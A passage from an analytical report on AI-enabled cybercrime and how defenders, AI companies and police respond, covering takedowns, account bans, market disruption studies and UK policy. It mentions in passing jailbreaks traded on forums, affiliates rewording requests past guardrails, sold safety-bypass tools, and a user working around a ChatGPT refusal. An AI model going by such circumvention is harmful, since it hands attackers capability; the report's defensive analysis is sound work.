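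Kaiser's main reason for supporting automation was speed. Computer Weekly reported from the talk that a typical attack now takes four hours, so one that starts at midnight could be over before the staff arrive. Automation would also help with the fatigue she predicted. But the software sometimes locks out a real employee or disconnects a machine that people need.

Microsoft (2026) says its Defender software automatically contains more than 81,000 compromised accounts a month. This is good evidence that companies can use automatic containment on a large scale, but the figure comes from the seller and does not show how many of those intrusions would have ended in ransomware or how often the software was wrong.

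Kaiser also wanted companies to treat phone calls as a main route of attack, because AI can call hundreds of people without a call centre. She recommended new procedures for verifying callers. For example, an employee asked by phone to reset a password could hang up and ring back on a number from the company's own directory. This works equally well against cloned voices and human impostors, because the employee doesn't have to recognise the fake. Silent Ransom's thefts from law firms show that deceiving people can be very profitable even without advanced technology.

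### Disrupting a market with spare channels

Kaiser's last recommendation was that defenders, AI companies, payment processors and hosting firms work together against the underground market. She expected police action and financial pressure to cause "real friction". But she had said that each sales channel serves as a backup for the others, which suggests that sellers can survive almost any takedown. Both claims can be true if friction means that sellers lose customers and face higher costs but stay in business.

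A close parallel is the trade in DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need little skill, prices start at a few dollars a month, and many sellers use Telegram. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that more than half of the seized sites came back, after a median of one day.

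Not all the customers followed, however, and the revived sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but only for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 hardly reduced attacks, although forum discussions suggested that users felt less safe and some operators had quit.

Takedowns of botnets (networks of hacked computers) have had similarly brief effects. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites an earlier study in which most effects were minimal after six weeks, though takedowns that included a seizure appeared to work best in the long term.

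Another approach is to leave the market open but make purchases unreliable. Gallo, Heath and colleagues tested this in *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) with 392 people in small simulated markets, each with three sellers and four buyers. In some markets, one purchase in five failed to arrive, and the buyer was not told why. Gains from trade there, as a share of the maximum possible, were 70% lower than in undisturbed markets, and sellers earned 63% less. Replacing a fifth of the buyers' ratings with random ones had no effect on gains from trade.

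An AI company could do something similar by closing stolen accounts soon after criminals buy them. A spare Telegram channel would not help a seller whose accounts kept failing. But the participants were trading for points, and people who pay 10 cents for a stolen account may already expect some to fail. The largest seller also had a bigger market share in the disrupted markets (59% compared with 41%), so this tactic could leave one dominant criminal supplier.

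In September 2026 Microsoft led an operation much like the one Kaiser had called for. It targeted EvilTokens, an AI email-fraud service sold on Telegram for $1,500 plus $500 a month. Greig (2026) reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. The partners included OpenAI, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. London police arrested two men and later released them on bail.

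EvilTokens is also some of the best evidence for Kaiser's concern about the market itself. It launched in February 2026, the same month Halcyon's count surged, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Its chatbot searched those inboxes for payment discussions and suggested whom to impersonate. But the price would have kept out most casual beginners, the service relied on several AI models rather than one built for crime, and it was used for fraud, not ransomware.

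It is too early to know whether its customers have found a replacement. In March Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that criminals often switch to another service after a takedown, but argued that constant pressure raises their costs and stops any one service from dominating. It said that RedVDS, which rented computers to fraudsters for $24 a month (Euronews, *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses*, 2026), had lost more than 95% of its infrastructure since January. That loss hurt the operators, but it does not show how much fraud the takedown prevented.

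Displacement may have affected Halcyon's numbers. On 28 January 2026, American authorities seized RAMP, a Russian-language forum important to ransomware groups, according to the security company InfraShield. The seizure did not prevent the February surge in posts about AI tools, and it may have contributed to the surge if RAMP's sellers moved to forums and channels that Halcyon was watching.

### KillSec and earlier operations against gangs

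On 1 October 2026 European police announced that they had shut down KillSec, a ransomware group they blamed for about 1,000 attacks, at least half of them successful. They arrested a 16-year-old in Spain, whom they identified as the group's main administrator, and two other suspects in Romania and Britain.

KillSec shows how accessible ransomware had become without dark LLMs. *Authorities dismantle KillSec group, arrest members across Europe* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the group began renting out its software in June 2024 for a $250 entry fee and let affiliates keep 88% of each ransom. The suspected administrator would have been about 14 at the time. The group mostly broke in through known flaws in servers whose owners had not updated them, and Cimpanu's account does not mention AI.

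KillSec named victims until three days before the seizure, so the police stopped an active operation. But investigators had been pursuing the group since early 2025, according to *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026), and it kept attacking during that time. *Police Shut Down KillSec Ransomware, Identify Alleged Teen Leader* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that police secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data. Copies may still exist elsewhere.

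Smeets, Herczeg and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend separating the damage to one group from the effect on ransomware as a whole, and asking how long each lasts. The damage to KillSec was severe, but the wider effect depends on what its affiliates do next, and they can easily join another gang.

The splintering of the big gangs may help the police. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* argues that closing individual brands now achieves less, but more criminals depend on careless suppliers and live in countries that will extradite them. TRM Labs sells cryptocurrency tracing to investigators, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the KillSec arrests are consistent with it.

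*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, is the best study of earlier operations. It covers 29 arrests, sanctions, takedowns and other interventions against ransomware groups up to March 2024. In 12 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, seven groups stopped afterwards, eight continued and two changed their names.

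It is encouraging that seven of the 17 groups stopped, but some might have stopped anyway. The study cites an estimate that the average ransomware brand lasted only 70 days in 2022. Groups that continued usually named fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The raw numbers also make the fall in victims of LockBit, the most famous gang, look larger than it was. They include 1,574 victims from before the police operation of February 2024 and 19 from after it, but the data ended about two weeks after the operation. In the eight months before the operation, LockBit named 672 victims, or about 38 every two weeks. Its rate therefore fell by about half, and two weeks is too short to tell whether the fall lasted.

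LockBit's income fell much further, by almost 80% according to Chainalysis figures cited in *Inside LockBit* (2025), but the group resumed its attacks and stayed active. Meurs and colleagues recommended frequent small operations over occasional big ones. Their sample is too small to test this, and the weak result of the second round of DDoS seizures is a reason to doubt it.

Financial pressure can reach several gangs at once, because they share launderers. In June 2026, police arrested two alleged administrators of AudiA6, an alleged laundering service, and seized more than 30 servers, according to FDIC OIG. The suspects may also have run a crime forum, so the arrests could have disrupted two services. Police froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency, about 0.2% of what AudiA6 had allegedly laundered, though they also seized property and more than 80 vehicles.

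### If AI has added little so far

If Hughes, Collier and Thomas are right that AI has given most criminals little new ability, maintaining guardrails is among the most useful things AI companies can do. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports that forum members' jailbreaks grew more elaborate in the first half of 2026, apparently because the companies had been fairly successful at blocking them. A guardrail that can be broken is still useful if getting past it takes more skill or patience than most beginners have. It does much less to stop experienced crews, such as the affiliates who simply reworded their requests.

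Microsoft has also sued criminals who develop and sell tools for bypassing the safety measures of AI services, including its own (Masada, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*). On the sceptical view, these tools are a better target than a chatbot that hardly works, because a reliable bypass would give many unskilled people access to a capable model.

The sceptical view also gives journalists and security companies a reason not to promote criminal brands. Dark LLMs received substantial press coverage and appeared in security companies' marketing, but the Cambridge archive had fewer than 25 threads about WormGPT at any one time. New sellers can use a famous name instead of earning a reputation. Reporters could describe what a tool does without giving its name, its price or any untested success rate.

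Withholding a product's name also has drawbacks. Publicity can hurt a seller, as it apparently did with the first WormGPT, and other researchers can't easily check a security company's claims about a product it doesn't name.

Police can also directly warn people who are curious about attack services. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

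The NCA later set up fake DDoS services that warned anyone who registered. A fake dark LLM could warn would-be hackers in the same way and make them suspicious of real dark LLMs. This might work well on the amateurs Kaiser describes, but probably not on professional affiliates, who already know they are breaking the law.

### Bans, access limits and models nobody can recall

People who think mainstream models matter most look first to the companies that run them. These companies can close a criminal's account, as Anthropic did with the seller of AI-built ransomware, and pass evidence to the police.

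OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several such bans. In one case, the company closed accounts used to run a romance scam, probably from Cambodia, that likely defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers had used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to do office work such as analysing their financial accounts.

Another case shows that a model's refusal may not stop an operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used locally run models. OpenAI banned the account, but warned that such users may turn to different models at different stages.

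A ransomware gang has fewer resources than a government, but it can also switch models easily. Aur0ra's operators already used several companies' models. Bans would therefore work better if AI companies and services such as OpenRouter told each other which users they had banned. The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many attacks a ban prevented, because a banned criminal may return the same day.

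Companies could go further by reserving their most capable models, or the least restricted use of them, for customers whose identity and work they have checked. One criminal claimed to have paid $500 for a verified security team's account, which suggests that such restrictions do hinder them. But the restrictions also give criminals a reason to steal verified accounts or cheat the checks, and Kaiser found tools for beating identity checks in the same markets. Strict limits would also hurt small companies and independent researchers who need a capable model to find their own weaknesses but can't easily prove who they are.

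Bans and access limits don't affect open-weight models that criminals have already downloaded. The value of restricting commercial models therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. If open-weight models take a year to catch up, the restrictions give defenders a year to fix the weaknesses that a model at that level could find. If ReliaQuest is right that open-weight models are often good enough already, the restrictions give defenders much less time.

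### Britain's measures of October and November 2026

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced plans to spend money on both repairing weaknesses and responding to AI agents, according to Poireault.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
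| First phase of a national Cyber Shield, including £25 million for AI and security innovators | £60 million |
| National Agentic Security Unit, to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots | £40 million |
| Stronger public-sector defences using AI | £24 million |

These sums total £314 million, though much of the institute's work is unrelated to ransomware. The NCSC will also run a new centre for AI and cyber security in Manchester.

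On 3 November the government cut the price of Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security precautions, by 75% for small and medium-sized firms. They now pay between £80 and £125 plus tax. More than 230 businesses have signed a pledge that lets them refer smaller suppliers for free certification.

The discount targets the firms Kaiser worries about most and encourages the precautions that Richard Horne said organisations had neglected. But the fee is only a small part of the cost for a company that has to replace an obsolete server. Finding weak machines is also easier than getting their owners to fix them. The NCSC sent 110,000 notifications and alerts about PHP2Shell, a recent set of flaws, but that figure does not measure how many recipients installed the fix.

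None of these measures has been in place long enough to have a measurable effect. A useful early test would be whether the time between an alert and a repair shortens, which should happen well before the number of attacks changes.

### Measures that help whoever is right

Phishing-resistant login, prompt updates and protected backups make sense on all three views, because they work the same way whether a person or an AI agent is attacking. The evidence for them comes mostly from investigations of how attacks succeeded rather than from controlled comparisons.

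A phishing-resistant login uses a security key or passkey that responds only to the genuine website, so even an employee who believes a perfectly written email has no password or code to give to a fake page. Ordinary login codes offer less protection because an attacker can pass them on to the real site while the victim is logging in. Microsoft says its software disrupts more than 45,000 of these attacks a month.

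EvilTokens tricked victims into entering a code in their browser to approve a criminal's device, which they thought was their own. This can work even when the victim uses a security key, because the sign-in page is genuine. Companies therefore also need to block this sign-in method wherever they don't use it. Changing the password did not always remove the intruder, which supports Kaiser's advice to revoke tokens automatically.

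Installing updates promptly would have closed KillSec's main way in and several of the flaws that AI agents exploited in 2026. Updates don't help before a fix exists, so companies also need to limit what an intruder can reach with one account. Kaiser recommended giving each user only the access their job requires and reviewing that access when they change roles.

Protected backups are especially important if Kaiser is right about amateurs, because victims of a group like Sicarii can't recover their files by paying. She recommended immutable backups, which nobody can alter or delete for a set period. Meurs said in Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PhD student* that only about five in 100 organisations could recover from their backups and the other 95 paid.

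That payment rate is far above the estimates from Chainalysis and Coveware, so it probably does not apply to victims in general. It is still a good reason for companies to practise restoring their systems, though backups do not stop a gang from publishing stolen data.

Victims can help each other by reporting attacks. Dutch police once recovered about 200 decryption keys from a ransomware group, but could give them only to victims who had reported being attacked.

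Measures beyond these basics depend more on which view is right. If Kaiser is right about a large influx of amateurs, automatic containment is worth its occasional mistakes, and police should keep pursuing the sellers on Telegram. If the sceptics are right, shutting down those sellers will barely affect ransomware, and investigators would do better to pursue gangs, access brokers and launderers.

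If mainstream models and agents are the main danger, shutting down another tool like WormGPT would not stop crews that use Cursor or OpenRouter. Companies would also have less time to install fixes, because an agent can turn a published update into an attack. A firm that now tests each update for a month might have to install the most urgent ones within a day and accept that some will break something.
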